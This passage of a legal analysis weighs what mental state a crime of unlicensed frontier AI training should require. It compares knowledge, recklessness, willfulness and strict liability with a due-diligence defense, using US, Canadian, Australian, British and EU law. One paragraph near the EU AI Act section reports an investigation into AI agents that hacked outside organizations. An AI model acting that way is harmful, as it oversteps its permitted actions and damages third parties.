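*Freed*, the hand grenade case, supports convicting a developer that did not know it lacked a license. *Ruan* supports requiring proof that it knew. Federal law makes it a crime, "except as authorized", to knowingly or intentionally distribute a controlled substance. Xiulu Ruan and Shakeel Kahn were licensed doctors, and juries convicted them of prescribing drugs outside their authority. Ruan received more than 20 years in prison and Kahn 25.

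The Supreme Court held that "knowingly or intentionally" also applied to the authorization clause. Once a doctor produces evidence that he had authorization, prosecutors must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that he knew he was acting without it, or intended to. The Court sent both cases back to the appeals courts.

This bears directly on the model offense because a licensing law also forbids an activity except with permission. The majority emphasized that authorization separated wrongful prescriptions from useful ones, as a license would separate criminal training from lawful training. It also relied on the statute's express mental-state requirement and severe penalties, and a legislature could include both in the model offense.

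The Court's remaining reason, that the rule defining a valid prescription was vague, applies only to some developers. A company that never applied for a license can hardly be unsure whether it has one. But a company with a license for a particular project might change the design and honestly believe that the license still covers the training run. That company is the closest counterpart to Ruan and Kahn, who faced prosecution for exceeding their licenses. The Court refused to convict doctors based on what a reasonable doctor would have believed, so a developer with an honest but careless belief about its license might also avoid conviction.

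Justice Alito, who agreed only with the result, thought the majority had confused an element of the offense with a defense. He considered authorization an affirmative defense that the defendant would ordinarily have to prove. Drafters could adopt that approach expressly. It would suit licensing well because a licensed developer should have the license document. However, the model offense as written leaves the burden with the prosecution.

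*Freed* and *Ruan* are compatible. The firearms statute in *Freed* did not expressly require a mental state, and possessing a grenade is alarming whether or not it is registered. *Ruan* concerned prescribing medicine, which society wants doctors to do. Frontier training falls between the two. Its scale should alert a developer that it is likely to be regulated, but under a licensing system officials are expected to approve some runs.

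*Rehaif* would help a developer whose license had lapsed. Hamid Rehaif came to the United States on a student visa and was later dismissed from his university. Prosecutors charged him with possessing firearms while unlawfully in the country, and the Supreme Court held that they had to prove he knew he was there unlawfully as well as that he had the guns. A company that doesn't know its license has lapsed because a clerk forgot to renew it has made a comparable mistake about its own status. It deserves a penalty for poor administration, but probably not a serious criminal conviction.

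### Knowing that the law requires a license

The strongest authority against requiring knowledge of the law is *United States v. International Minerals & Chemical Corp.* (1971). A company shipped acids without writing "Corrosive Liquid" on the shipping papers, as a regulation required. The statute punished anyone who "knowingly violates any such regulation", which sounds as if the defendant must know the regulation. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that knowledge of the facts was enough. It reasoned that dangerous products are so likely to be regulated that anyone who knowingly handles them must be presumed to be aware of the regulation.

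Justice Stewart anticipated the trading firm's complaint in his dissent. He thought the ruling would make little difference to regular shippers, because juries would readily infer that they knew the rules, and would mainly affect the casual shipper who sent one regulated article in a lifetime. The trading firm is also new to a regulated activity, but its training run is so large that it has a much weaker excuse than someone sending a single parcel.

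*Liparota* makes the position less certain. Liparota, who co-owned a Chicago sandwich shop, bought food stamps from an undercover agent three times, once paying $300 for $500 worth. The statute applied to anyone who "knowingly" acquired food stamps in a way the statute or regulations did not authorize. The Supreme Court held 6–2 that prosecutors had to prove Liparota knew his purchases were unauthorized. The majority denied that this created an ignorance-of-the-law defense. It compared the offense to receiving stolen goods, where the buyer must know the goods are stolen but need not know that buying them is a crime.

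Justice White, dissenting, returned to the example of the unlicensed security. He thought that even if the seller had to know he had no permit, he did not have to know that the law required one. The model offense should draw the same distinction. The trading firm knows that it has no government license to train a model, but not that it needs one.

The phrase "without a license" describes a fact about the company, which fits White's reading. If drafters wrote "in a manner not authorized by law" instead, a court following *Liparota* would probably acquit the trading firm. Even "without a license" leaves some risk, because a defense lawyer could argue that a defendant cannot knowingly lack a license they have never heard of. The statute should therefore state that prosecutors need not prove the defendant knew about the licensing requirement.

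A similar provision could cover a developer that leaves fine-tuning out of its compute total because it misread the statute. In *Rehaif*, the Court distinguished ignorance of the criminal law from a mistake about a "collateral" legal matter, such as immigration status, which can negate an element of the offense. The definition of training compute is part of the licensing law itself, so a mistake about it looks more like ignorance of the law. But the food stamp rules in *Liparota* were also part of the law the defendant had broken, so a court could rule either way unless the statute settles the question.

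### Three versions of the model offense

The following drafts differ only in the position of "knowingly":

- **Version A:** A person who *knowingly* trains an AI model, uses more than 10^26 operations in doing so, and does all this without a license commits a crime.
- **Version B:** A person who trains an AI model, *knowingly* uses more than 10^26 operations in doing so, and does all this without a license commits a crime.
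- **Version C:** A person who trains an AI model, uses more than 10^26 operations in doing so, and *knowingly* does all this without a license commits a crime.

The table describes the case where a court applies "knowingly" only to the clause that contains it and to anything that clause refers back to. Version A then requires knowledge of the training, Version B adds knowledge of the amount, and Version C adds knowledge that the license is missing.

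| Developer | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defiant | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| Unaware | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty, unless the court requires knowledge that the run was unauthorized |
| Miscalculating | Guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Unmeasuring | Guilty | Guilty if willfully blind | Guilty if willfully blind |

The miscalculating developer is not guilty under Versions B and C because it learned that it had exceeded the threshold only after training ended. If it then fine-tuned the model without a license, it would be guilty, because it would be adding to a total it knew was over the threshold.

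Courts might not respect these differences. Under the default in *Flores-Figueroa*, a judge could extend "knowingly" in Version A to the amount and the missing license, which would turn it into Version C. A legislature that wants Version A has to state that prosecutors need not prove knowledge of the amount. Version C is the best of the three if the statute adds that ignorance of the licensing requirement is no defense. The trading firm would then be guilty, but the company with a lapsed license would not be, as it would under a literal reading of Version B.

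### Recklessness about the threshold

A legislature could keep the knowledge requirement for the training and the missing license but require only recklessness about the amount, meaning conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustified risk. The developer that did not measure the amount would then clearly be guilty, without proof of willful blindness, because its head of training thought the run would very likely pass the threshold and went ahead anyway.

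Recklessness would also cover developers that take a smaller risk of passing the threshold. Suppose a company forecasts 9×10^25 operations, and its forecasting errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 percent. It has about a 13 percent chance of passing the threshold. With a forecast of 8×10^25 and the same percentage error, the chance is about 0.6 percent. The law sets no percentage at which a risk becomes substantial, but a jury could reasonably treat these two companies differently. It could also consider why the company took the risk, and avoiding the wait for a license is a poor reason.

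The miscalculating developer would probably still be acquitted, because nobody at the company realized that the assumed chip speed might be wrong. The result could change if an engineer had warned that the chips might run a third faster than planned and the company had carried on without keeping a running count.

Prosecutors have struggled to prove recklessness against makers of dangerous products. Just Security describes Indiana's prosecution of Ford for reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people. Prosecutors argued that executives knew about a design flaw and disregarded the danger to save money, but the jury acquitted the company. Recklessness about a compute threshold should be easier to prove, because the developer's own forecasts may include the training run's expected compute, and prosecutors would not have to show that anyone foresaw a death.

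A careful company that records a 5 percent chance of crossing the threshold in such a forecast gives prosecutors evidence that it saw the risk, while a company that never considers the risk is at most negligent. One possible remedy, suggested by the age records in *X-Citement Video*, is a separate rule that requires developers to record a forecast before any run that might come near the threshold and penalizes those that don't.

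## The case for requiring willfulness

The trading firm would still be guilty if prosecutors had to prove only that it knew the facts. A legislature that finds this too harsh can require willfulness, so that prosecutors must also prove the developer knew its conduct was unlawful. The Supreme Court has varied in how much knowledge of the law it requires for willfulness. In tax cases, the defendant must know of the particular duty he violated, but in the leading case on unlicensed gun dealing, the dealer only had to know that he was breaking the law in some way.

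### Knowledge of a particular duty

John Cheek, an American Airlines pilot, stopped filing income tax returns after 1979 and at one point claimed 60 withholding allowances. He said he sincerely believed that his wages were not income and that the government was enforcing the tax laws unconstitutionally. The trial judge told the jury that an honest but unreasonable belief was no defense, and the jury convicted him. The Supreme Court vacated the judgment in *Cheek v. United States* (1991). The majority defined willfulness as the "voluntary, intentional violation of a known legal duty" and reasoned that a person who sincerely believes a duty doesn't exist can't know of it, however foolish the belief.

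The majority would not excuse Cheek for thinking the tax laws invalid, because that belief showed he knew what they required. He could have paid the tax and sued for a refund. Justice Scalia found it impossible to understand why this belief should be treated differently from a misunderstanding of the law, since a person who thinks a law is void doesn't think it imposes a duty either. Under the majority's rule, a developer that considers licensing unconstitutional would have to challenge the law in court, and could not train without a license and then offer its sincere belief as a defense. But a developer that honestly misreads the definition of training compute as excluding fine-tuning would have a complete defense, and the court would not have to decide whether the mistake was one of fact or of law.

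The Supreme Court dealt with a numerical threshold in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994). Banks and casinos had to report cash transactions above $10,000, and federal law made it a crime to willfully split a transaction to avoid the report. Waldemar Ratzlaf, who owed a casino $160,000, went from bank to bank buying cashier's checks for less than $10,000 each. He admitted that he did this to avoid the report, but the justices held, five to four, that prosecutors also had to prove he knew the splitting was illegal.

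The majority pointed out that people often have acceptable reasons for staying under a threshold. A small business owner might deposit $9,500 twice a week to reduce the risk of a tax audit, and someone else might make small deposits for fear that a bank's reports would make a burglary more likely. Many taxpayers gave $10,000 on December 31 and another $10,000 the next day to stay within a gift-tax limit. AI developers would also plan around a threshold. A developer that caps a run at 9×10^25 operations is obeying the licensing law, but if the law also forbade dividing a project into smaller runs, some developers might honestly mistake that for permitted planning. Justice Blackmun replied in dissent that anyone who splits transactions to avoid a report already knows that the government regulates the area. His argument applies to a company that counts operations to stay below 10^26, but not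 to the trading firm, which doesn't know there is a threshold.

### The unlicensed gun dealer

The Supreme Court's *Bryan v. United States* (1998) is closer to the model offense because it concerned a license. In 1968, Congress made unlicensed gun dealing a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. The statute did not mention a mental state, so the offense was arguably one of strict liability. In 1986, in a law meant to protect law-abiding gun owners, Congress required proof that the dealer acted "willfully".

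Sillasse Bryan had other people buy pistols for him in Ohio, assured them that he would file off the serial numbers, and resold the guns without a federal license on Brooklyn street corners known for drug dealing. Prosecutors had ample evidence that he knew he was breaking the law, but none that he knew about the licensing requirement. His lawyer asked the judge to tell the jury that this knowledge was necessary for a conviction. The judge refused, and the jury found him guilty.

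The Supreme Court upheld the conviction 6–3. The majority explained that *Cheek* and *Ratzlaf* involved highly technical statutes that could trap people whose conduct appeared innocent. Bryan faced no such danger because the jury had found that he knew his conduct was unlawful. The Ninth Circuit's *14.3 Firearms—Dealing, Importing, or Manufacturing Without License*, a guide to jury instructions, likewise requires the dealer to know that the conduct is unlawful, but not to know of the licensing requirement.

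Justice Scalia, one of the three dissenters on the U.S. Supreme Court, asked which law a defendant must know he is breaking. He argued that the majority's reasoning would make Bryan guilty of willfully dealing without a license even if he knew only that he was evading New York City's sales tax, or that he had double-parked the car he sold the guns from. Scalia would have required the defendant to know generally that selling guns without a license is illegal, but not to be able to cite the statute.

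His objection is even more troublesome for AI training. Suppose the trading firm has never heard of the licensing law but knows that it copied some of its training data illegally. Under *Bryan*, prosecutors could argue that it willfully trained without a license, even though the only wrongdoing it was aware of concerned the data. The majority did not say how closely the wrongdoing a defendant knows about must relate to the offense charged.

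It is also unclear which precedent a court would follow if the model offense said only "willfully". *Bryan* concerned licensing, but a large training run is much more like Cheek's tax paperwork than street pistol sales. Drafters should avoid the word and require proof that the defendant *knew the run needed a license*. That wording would adopt Scalia's position and exclude convictions based on the defendant's knowledge of breaking an unrelated law.

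### Who needs the protection

Training a model is lawful in itself and often useful, so a developer can't tell from the activity alone that it may be committing a crime. Booking chips is ordinary business, whereas Bryan's promise to remove serial numbers from guns is hard to explain innocently. This is the best argument for willfulness, but requiring factual knowledge already protects a developer that doesn't know it has passed 10^26 operations. Requiring willfulness makes a difference only for a developer that knows the relevant facts but is wrong about the law.

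Few frontier AI companies would be in that position, since they follow legislation about their products closely and sometimes lobby over it. The people most likely to benefit are newcomers such as the trading firm, and researchers who work just below the threshold and misread the counting rules. A university laboratory might complete a run of 9×10^25 operations, then continue training the model for a second project, thinking that the count starts again. Imprisoning its director would punish a misreading, and fear of prison could lead other laboratories to stay well below the threshold or avoid follow-up work.

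The possibility that the law will change is a limited reason to require willfulness. If officials can only raise the threshold, as the FRONTIER Act proposes, changing it will not make a previously lawful training run a crime. But a new rule about which operations count could criminalize a project that a developer planned under the old rule. A willfulness requirement would protect a developer that missed the change. A long notice period before the rule took effect would also protect that developer, without excusing anyone who never looked at the law.

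The argument for requiring willfulness is strongest when the penalty is a long prison sentence and much weaker when it is a modest fine. If a conviction can bring ten years in prison, requiring proof that defendants knew they were breaking the law helps protect people from serving that time because they misunderstood it.

### How Congress moved away from willfulness

After *Ratzlaf*, prosecutors had to drop many pending cases, according to the Justice Department's *2033. Structuring*, an archived page from its manual for prosecutors. Agents had generally not gathered evidence of whether defendants knew that splitting transactions was illegal, and people already convicted began asking courts to undo their convictions. Congress removed the willfulness requirement from that crime in September 1994, about eight months after the decision. A willfulness requirement can obstruct enforcement, but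 much of the disruption in this case came from the sudden change. Most appeals courts had not required this evidence before, so agents had little reason to collect it. Investigators working under a new licensing law would know from the start what they had to prove.

Congress later addressed the same problem in a licensing crime. Section 1960 of the federal criminal code sets a prison term of up to five years for running an unlicensed money transmitting business, which moves customers' money for a fee. Justia's *2018 US Code* (2018) reproduces an early version that covered a business "knowingly operated" without a state license. A 1994 amendment changed the wording to "intentionally operated". In 2001 Congress rewrote the section to apply "whether or not the defendant knew that the operation was required to be licensed". According to a House report, the change was meant to avoid the problems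 *Ratzlaf* had caused.

The Fourth Circuit applied the new wording in *United States v. Talebnejad* (2006). Farhad Talebnejad ran two money transmitting businesses from his parents' home in Maryland. He had looked into licenses in 1995 but decided against getting them because he couldn't afford them and believed the law didn't apply to him. A trial judge dismissed the charges against him and his parents, but the appeals court reinstated the charges. It held that the Constitution did not entitle them to a defense of ignorance of the licensing law, because running a business is active conduct and the prosecution still had to prove they knew the relevant facts, including that the business was unlicensed. Maryland's own offense required a "knowing and willful" violation, but the court would not read that requirement into the federal statute.

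Section 1960, which covers unlicensed money transfer businesses, requires the defendant to know that the license is missing but not that the law requires one. Training a model is at least as active as running a money transfer business, so Congress could probably leave willfulness out of the model offense too, though whether it should is a policy question.

### Willfulness as prosecution policy

The executive branch has since restored some of what Congress removed. On April 7, 2025, Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche issued a memorandum telling federal prosecutors to stop using criminal cases to impose regulatory frameworks on digital assets such as cryptocurrency (Cohen, Wible and colleagues, *DOJ Announces Policy Ending “Regulation by Prosecution” of Digital Assets*). Fenwick's *DOJ Memo Refocuses Digital Assets Enforcement Priorities, Dissolves Crypto-Enforcement Unit* reports that Blanche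 directed them not to charge unlicensed money transmitting in these cases without evidence that the defendant knew of the licensing requirement and willfully violated it. He acknowledged that the law does not require such evidence and described the restriction as discretionary. Exceptions need the deputy attorney general's approval, according to the DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group.

The policy has a significant gap. Another branch of section 1960 covers people who transmit money that they know comes from crime or will promote it. L0la L33tz points out in *The DOJ Crypto Memo Is Not A Carte Blanche* that Blanche left this branch out of the policy, and that prosecutors had used it against the developers of Tornado Cash and Samourai Wallet, two tools that make cryptocurrency transfers harder to trace.

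Prosecutors still bring charges under the licensing law. In November 2026, a federal jury in Santa Ana, California, convicted a woman of operating an unlicensed money transmitting business and of five counts of money laundering (*Woman Convicted of Money Laundering, Operating Unlicensed Bitcoin Business*, 2026). Prosecutors said she had met an undercover agent posing as a drug dealer. The case is consistent with the 2025 priorities, which include the use of digital assets in trafficking.

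Civic Source's *18 U.S.C. § 1960* shows that the wording of the statute has not changed, so prosecutors can apply a willfulness test to one industry and a stricter rule to everyone else. This flexibility may suit an AI licensing law, since officials could start cautiously while developers learn the rules. But a later official can withdraw the willfulness policy, which would leave a developer planning an expensive training run with little protection.

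### The export-control model

Of the fields in which federal crimes already require willfulness, export control is the closest to AI. Whether an exporter needs a license can depend on a product's technical specifications, so an honest company may misunderstand the rules.

In January 2025 U.S. Senator Josh Hawley introduced the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*, which borrowed this standard. The bill would ban importing AI technology from China and exporting it to China. A person who "willfully" violated either ban would face the criminal penalties of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, while civil penalties would not require willfulness.

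The mental state required by Hawley's bill varies by offense. The bill would forbid Americans to "intentionally" conduct AI research or development in China or with certain Chinese organizations, with fines of up to $100 million for a company, and to "knowingly" finance some Chinese AI businesses. The research ban most resembles a training offense, and its text does not require willfulness. The bill is therefore a precedent for requiring willfulness in AI trade crimes, but not clearly in crimes that cover building AI.

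### Proving that a developer knew the rule

Requiring willfulness gives a company a reason not to consult a lawyer. The defiant developer's chief executive received written advice that would be damaging at trial, while a rival that never asked could plead ignorance. Justice Blackmun raised a related worry in *Cheek*, that taxpayers would cling to frivolous theories, hoping to convince a jury of their sincerity. The majority answered that the more unreasonable a belief is, the less likely a jury is to find that the defendant sincerely held it. Jurors could also consider that courts had rejected Cheek's arguments in his own civil cases, and that a lawyer had told him his theory about wages was frivolous.

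A regulator can create evidence of this kind in advance. The *Bryan* majority discussed an earlier case in which inspectors visited a gun dealer, pointed out his violations and gave him a copy of the regulations and an explanatory pamphlet. The court in that case concluded that he knew his obligations from that day. The *Ratzlaf* majority cited a prosecution in which visible notices about a currency reporting rule helped prove willfulness. The Treasury had also proposed making banks tell customers that splitting transactions was illegal, which would have made ignorance much harder to claim, but it withdrew the proposal in 1989.

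For AI training, a license application would prove that the applicant had heard of the rule, and a warning letter would prove that a developer that never applied had heard of it too. To reach newcomers, the law could require anyone renting a large number of chips to certify that they had read the licensing rule and to estimate the size of their training run. The trading firm would then learn of the law before it started training. The requirement would not reach a company that owned its chips unless chip sellers also had to obtain a certificate from buyers.

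The notice has to be specific. Just Security describes the prosecution of FedEx for shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies. The government alleged that two federal agencies and Congress had warned the company several times. During the trial, the judge asked to hear from two drug enforcement agents who had dealt with FedEx regularly but never told it to stop shipping for any online pharmacy. Prosecutors then dropped the case, four days into the trial, without explaining why. The comparison is loose because the charges required proof of more than knowledge of a licensing rule. Still, a letter naming a developer's project and stating that it needs a license would be far better evidence of willfulness than a general announcement to the industry.

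### Verdicts under *Cheek* and *Bryan*

| Developer | *Cheek*: knew of the particular duty | *Bryan*: knew the conduct was unlawful |
|---|---|---|
| Defiant | Guilty | Guilty |
| Unaware | Not guilty | Not guilty, though knowingly breaking another law might change the result |
| Miscalculating | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Unmeasuring | Guilty if willful blindness proves knowledge of the amount | Guilty on the same condition |

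The defiant developer's chief executive would be guilty even if he sincerely thought the licensing law was unconstitutional. The miscalculating developer knew the rule but believed its training run was too small to need a license, so it did not knowingly break the law.

The developer that did not measure its compute is harder to judge. The deleted logs would help the prosecution, much as Bryan's promise to file off serial numbers did, because they suggest that the head of training knew he had something to hide. He might testify that he believed the law applied only to developers that measured their compute. If the jury believed him, he would have a defense under either meaning of willfulness, but his order to delete the logs would make him hard to believe.

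A jury would have to acquit the trading firm on the facts given, though it could still face a civil penalty. If the regulator then wrote to explain the law and the firm trained the model further without a license, prosecutors could use the letter to prove that the new training was willful.

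## The case for strict liability with a due-diligence defense

A developer that trains without a license because of a miscalculation is guilty under strict liability and innocent if the offense requires knowledge, however careful it was. A due-diligence defense makes the verdict depend on care without requiring prosecutors to prove a mental state. The developer avoids conviction if it shows that it took all reasonable care to obey the law.

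### How Canada found a middle course

The leading authority is the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Sault Ste. Marie (City)* (1978). The Ontario city had hired Cherokee Disposal to get rid of its garbage. Cherokee covered a group of freshwater springs, piled waste on top to within twenty feet of a creek, and polluted the water. A court convicted Cherokee, and prosecutors also charged the city under a statute that punished anyone who discharged polluting material or who caused or permitted the discharge. A first offense carried a fine of up to $5,000, and a repeat offense could bring a year in prison.

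The lower courts disagreed about whether prosecutors had to prove a guilty mind. Justice Brian Dickson, writing for a unanimous Supreme Court, thought judges had too often seen only two choices. Requiring prosecutors to prove intent lets many polluters escape, and absolute liability convicts people who did nothing wrong. He found no evidence that absolute liability makes people more careful, and asked what more someone could do after taking every reasonable precaution. He also didn't expect it to save much court time, since judges hear evidence of care at sentencing anyway.

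Dickson sorted offenses into three classes:

- **Mens rea offenses:** Prosecutors must prove a state of mind such as intent, knowledge or recklessness. True crimes belong here, and so do regulatory offenses whose text uses a word like "knowingly".
- **Strict liability offenses:** Prosecutors prove only the prohibited act, but the defendant can avoid conviction by proving that it took all reasonable care. Public welfare offenses belong here by default.
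- **Absolute liability offenses:** The act alone is enough, and care is no defense. The legislature must make this clear.

In Canada, then, "strict liability" always includes the defense, whereas American lawyers use the term with or without one.

The defense takes two forms. A defendant may have reasonably believed in facts that would have made its conduct innocent, as a developer might if it relied on a well-tested meter that turned out to be wrong. Or it may have taken all reasonable steps to prevent the violation, as a developer might have done even though its automatic stop failed. The defendant must prove either form on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely true than not. Dickson put the burden on the defendant because usually only the defendant knows what precautions it took, especially if it is a large corporation.

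A company must show that it set up a proper system to prevent the offense and took reasonable steps to make the system work. The people who direct the company must have taken that care themselves. The city of Sault Ste. Marie had offered no evidence that it had taken such care, so the justices ordered a new trial.

The judgment also discusses a driver named Hickey, who was speeding but testified that he had trusted his speedometer, which a police test showed was broken. One Ontario court set aside his conviction, but a higher court restored it, treating speeding as an absolute liability offense. A developer who trusts a faulty compute meter makes the same kind of mistake, so a legislature that wants to excuse that mistake should write the defense into the statute.

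### Prison and the reversed burden

After Canada adopted its Charter of Rights and Freedoms in 1982, the courts had to decide which of these offenses could carry prison. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Section 94 BC Vehicle Act Reference* describes a British Columbia law that set a minimum prison sentence for driving with a suspended license, even for people who did not know about the suspension. In *Reference Re Section 94(2) of the Motor Vehicle Act (B.C.)* (1985), the Supreme Court of Canada held that absolute liability violates the right to liberty when combined with imprisonment, but not on its own. The court left room for exceptions in conditions such as war or an epidemic. A permanent licensing system would fit that exception badly, though a government might compare frontier AI to those emergencies.

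In *R. v. Wholesale Travel Group Inc. and Chedore* (1991), the Supreme Court of Canada considered whether a defendant could go to prison for failing to prove its own care. Prosecutors had charged a travel company with misleading advertising, which carried up to five years in prison. The justices agreed that negligence was enough fault for an offense with a prison term, but they split five to four over the burden of proof.

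Libman's *Is Presuming Guilt for Regulatory Offences still Constitutional but Wrong?*, written two decades after the ruling, sets out the competing opinions. Justice Cory, joined by one colleague, saw no violation of the presumption of innocence. He reasoned that a business that chooses to enter a regulated field accepts the responsibilities that come with it, and that regulation protects people who cannot protect themselves. Justice Iacobucci and two others found a violation but thought it justified because the accused has most of the relevant facts.

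Chief Justice Lamer, in dissent, objected that a judge might have a reasonable doubt about whether a defendant was careless and still have to convict. He wrote that "sending the innocent to jail is too high a price". He would have let Parliament presume negligence if the accused could rebut the presumption with less than full proof of care, or require full proof if it removed the prison term.

A witness told a parliamentary committee, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that a unanimous Supreme Court later affirmed the majority's ruling three times, though only briefly. Libman, an Ontario judge, still considers the ruling vulnerable. He proposes that prosecutors who want a prison sentence should have to say so before trial and prove mens rea. The reversed burden would apply only in other cases.

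*Wholesale Travel* also limits what a legislature can attach to the defense. The advertising statute required the company to prove its care and to correct its error promptly. The justices struck down the correction requirement because a company could be convicted under it without having been negligent. A similar requirement to report an accidental crossing would probably fail in Canada if the model offense carried a prison term.

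### Australia's reasonable mistake and Britain's failure to prevent

Dickson took the idea partly from Australia. In *Proudman v Dayman* (1941), a case about someone who let an unlicensed driver use a car, Justice Dixon of Australia's High Court explained that an honest and reasonable mistake of fact is generally an excuse. That reasoning would help an AI company that reasonably believed a clerk had renewed its license.

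The Australian defense is narrower than the Canadian one because it requires an actual mistaken belief, not just general care. Under the federal Criminal Code, the defendant must have considered whether the relevant facts existed, so a developer that never thought about its total could not use the defense. But the burden is lighter. Since *He Kaw Teh v The Queen* (1985), an accused person has only had to point to evidence of a reasonable mistake, which prosecutors must then disprove beyond a reasonable doubt. The Code is stricter for companies, which must prove their own due diligence. A court may count poor supervision or a failure to pass information to the right people as evidence against them.

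The United Kingdom allows a similar defense for a different kind of offense. Under the Bribery Act 2010, a company is guilty if someone acting for it pays a bribe to win business for it, unless the company proves that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Parliament extended the approach to fraud in 2023, and the new offense came into force on September 1, 2025. A large organization commits it when an employee, agent or other associate commits fraud intending to benefit the organization or its clients. Prosecutors don't have to show that senior managers knew about the fraud. The organization has a defense if it proves that its prevention procedures were reasonable in the circumstances, or that it was reasonable to have none. The penalty is an unlimited fine, and the offense doesn't apply to individual executives.

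A crime of "failure to prevent unlicensed training" would work well when a team trains a model without its directors' knowledge. It would work less well for mistakes, because the British failure-to-prevent offenses require somebody to have committed an underlying crime. If unlicensed training were a crime only when done knowingly, nobody at a developer that miscalculated would have committed it, so the company would not be liable.

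### Negligence in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act also punishes carelessness, but the authority bears the burden of proof. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission may fine a provider of a general-purpose AI model that "intentionally or negligently" breaks the relevant rules or fails to supply requested information. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider can respond to the preliminary findings before the Commission decides, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

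These fines are administrative penalties, and the Act does not require a training license. But it presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and it requires the provider to notify the Commission. A provider that carelessly undercounted its operations and so sent no notice could be fined.

The Court of Justice is likely to read "negligently" broadly. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), it allowed data protection authorities to fine a company that could not have been unaware that its conduct broke the rules, whether or not it realized this. The authorities did not have to prove that management knew about the conduct. If the Court reads the AI Act the same way, a developer that never asked what the rules were would have little chance of avoiding a fine by pleading ignorance.

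The EU's power to fine took effect on August 2, 2026, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* says the enforcement powers are meant to escalate, beginning with requests for information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

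In October, Euronews reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organizations (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). By late November the Commission was still asking both companies for details, and campaigners were urging it to use its full powers, including fines (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). The Commission appears not to have fined a model provider yet, so there is no decision showing what it would consider negligent.

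### What reasonable care would mean for compute

The regulator should publish a minimum standard for "all reasonable care", because if the statute left the term to the courts, developers would learn what it requires only after somebody's trial. The standard should include five precautions, each of which would have addressed part of the miscalculating developer's mistake.

The company needed a written estimate that recorded where each number came from. The chip speed was an assumption, and a short trial on the actual chips would have shown that it was too low. The estimate should also have included any fine-tuning the company planned to do later and the highest total the booking could produce. If the manufacturer rated each chip at a maximum of 2×10^15 operations per second, the booking could have reached twice the threshold.

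A developer's safety margin should reflect how far off its past estimates have been. A developer whose runs have exceeded their forecasts by as much as 30 percent should plan for no more than about 7.7×10^25 operations. The miscalculating developer's margin was too small because its run exceeded its forecast by 37.5 percent.

Metering the run and comparing the result with the plan would have revealed the error on the first day. The run was performing about 9.5×10^23 operations a day, while the plan assumed 6.9×10^23. It didn't cross the threshold until day 106.

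An *automatic stop* protects against people who see the count and continue training anyway. A stop set at 9.5×10^25 would have ended this run around day 100. The company could then have saved the partly trained model and applied for a license. The stop should also use a second measure, such as hours of chip use multiplied by the chips' maximum speed, because a stop that relies only on the main meter will fail if that meter is faulty.

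Finally, *someone outside the training team* should review the estimate and have the power to halt the run. The second engineer never questioned the chip speed, an easy mistake for a colleague who shares the same assumptions. A reviewer from another department or an outside firm is more likely to ask where the number came from.

### Large laboratories and small ones

A large laboratory could meet this standard on paper, because it can afford a compliance department to write policies and lawyers to present them in court. But a company does not have a working system if it sets an automatic stop and then raises the limit whenever a run gets close. Dickson's test covers this case because it also requires the company to take reasonable steps to make the system work. Courts should therefore ask for evidence that people used the controls, such as records of who overrode a stop and why.

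Small developers should be able to afford compliance, because a meter, an automatic stop and an outside reviewer would add very little to the cost of a dangerous run. At an assumed price of $2 an hour for each chip, the miscalculating developer's booking would have cost about $56 million. Britain's fraud offense applies only to organizations that meet at least two of three tests: more than 250 employees, more than £36 million in turnover and more than £18 million in assets. A similar exemption would be a mistake here, since a new AI company with 100 employees and no revenue could still raise enough money for a dangerous run.

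Small companies are more likely to lack written records. Skansen Interiors, a British refurbishment firm with about 30 employees, argued that a business of its size didn't need elaborate anti-bribery controls, and a jury convicted it in 2018. A standard form for the estimate and the daily count would help small developers avoid a similar conviction.

Even a developer that kept good records might worry that a court would judge it by what went wrong. *The Due Diligence Defence*, an article in the *Alberta Law Review*, examines how recent Canadian decisions use hindsight and contrasts this with the difficulty of designing systems for events that nobody has yet seen. After a crossing, someone can always name another check that would have prevented it. A published minimum standard would reduce this risk, because the court could compare the developer's precautions with what the regulator had asked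 for beforehand.

### Must the accused prove its innocence?

Suppose a judge thinks there is a 45 percent chance that a developer took all reasonable care. The judge would have to acquit if prosecutors had to prove negligence, but convict if the developer had to prove due diligence. Reversing the burden in this way seriously departs from the ordinary presumption of innocence, though it is less harsh on the defendant than absolute liability.

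The case for reversing the burden of proof depends on the developer having information that prosecutors lack. This is often true of training runs, but a licensing law could change it by requiring developers to keep logs and give inspectors access. Prosecutors with those logs would have less need for a reversed burden. A sensible compromise would make companies prove their diligence when they face only fines. An executive facing prison would only have to produce some evidence of care, and prosecutors would then have to disprove that care beyond a reasonable doubt.

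The U.S. Constitution probably allows a law to put the full burden of proving due diligence on the defendant. In *Patterson v. New York* (1977), the Supreme Court let a state require a murder defendant to prove extreme emotional disturbance, because that defense did not contradict any element of the crime. In *Martin v. Ohio* (1987), it let a state require a defendant to prove self-defense. But in *Mullaney v. Wilbur* (1975), it had rejected a Maine rule that presumed malice, which the state's law treated as part of murder, unless the defendant proved that he had killed in the heat of passion.

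The statute's wording could therefore decide whether it is constitutional. Congress could punish unlicensed training above 10^26 operations and add a separate defense of due diligence. If it instead punished "negligent" training and told juries to presume negligence, the law would probably be unconstitutional. Oddly, the legislature gains more freedom over the burden of proof by removing fault from the definition of the crime. The Court in *Patterson* acknowledged limits to this freedom, and a long prison sentence would make a challenge more likely.

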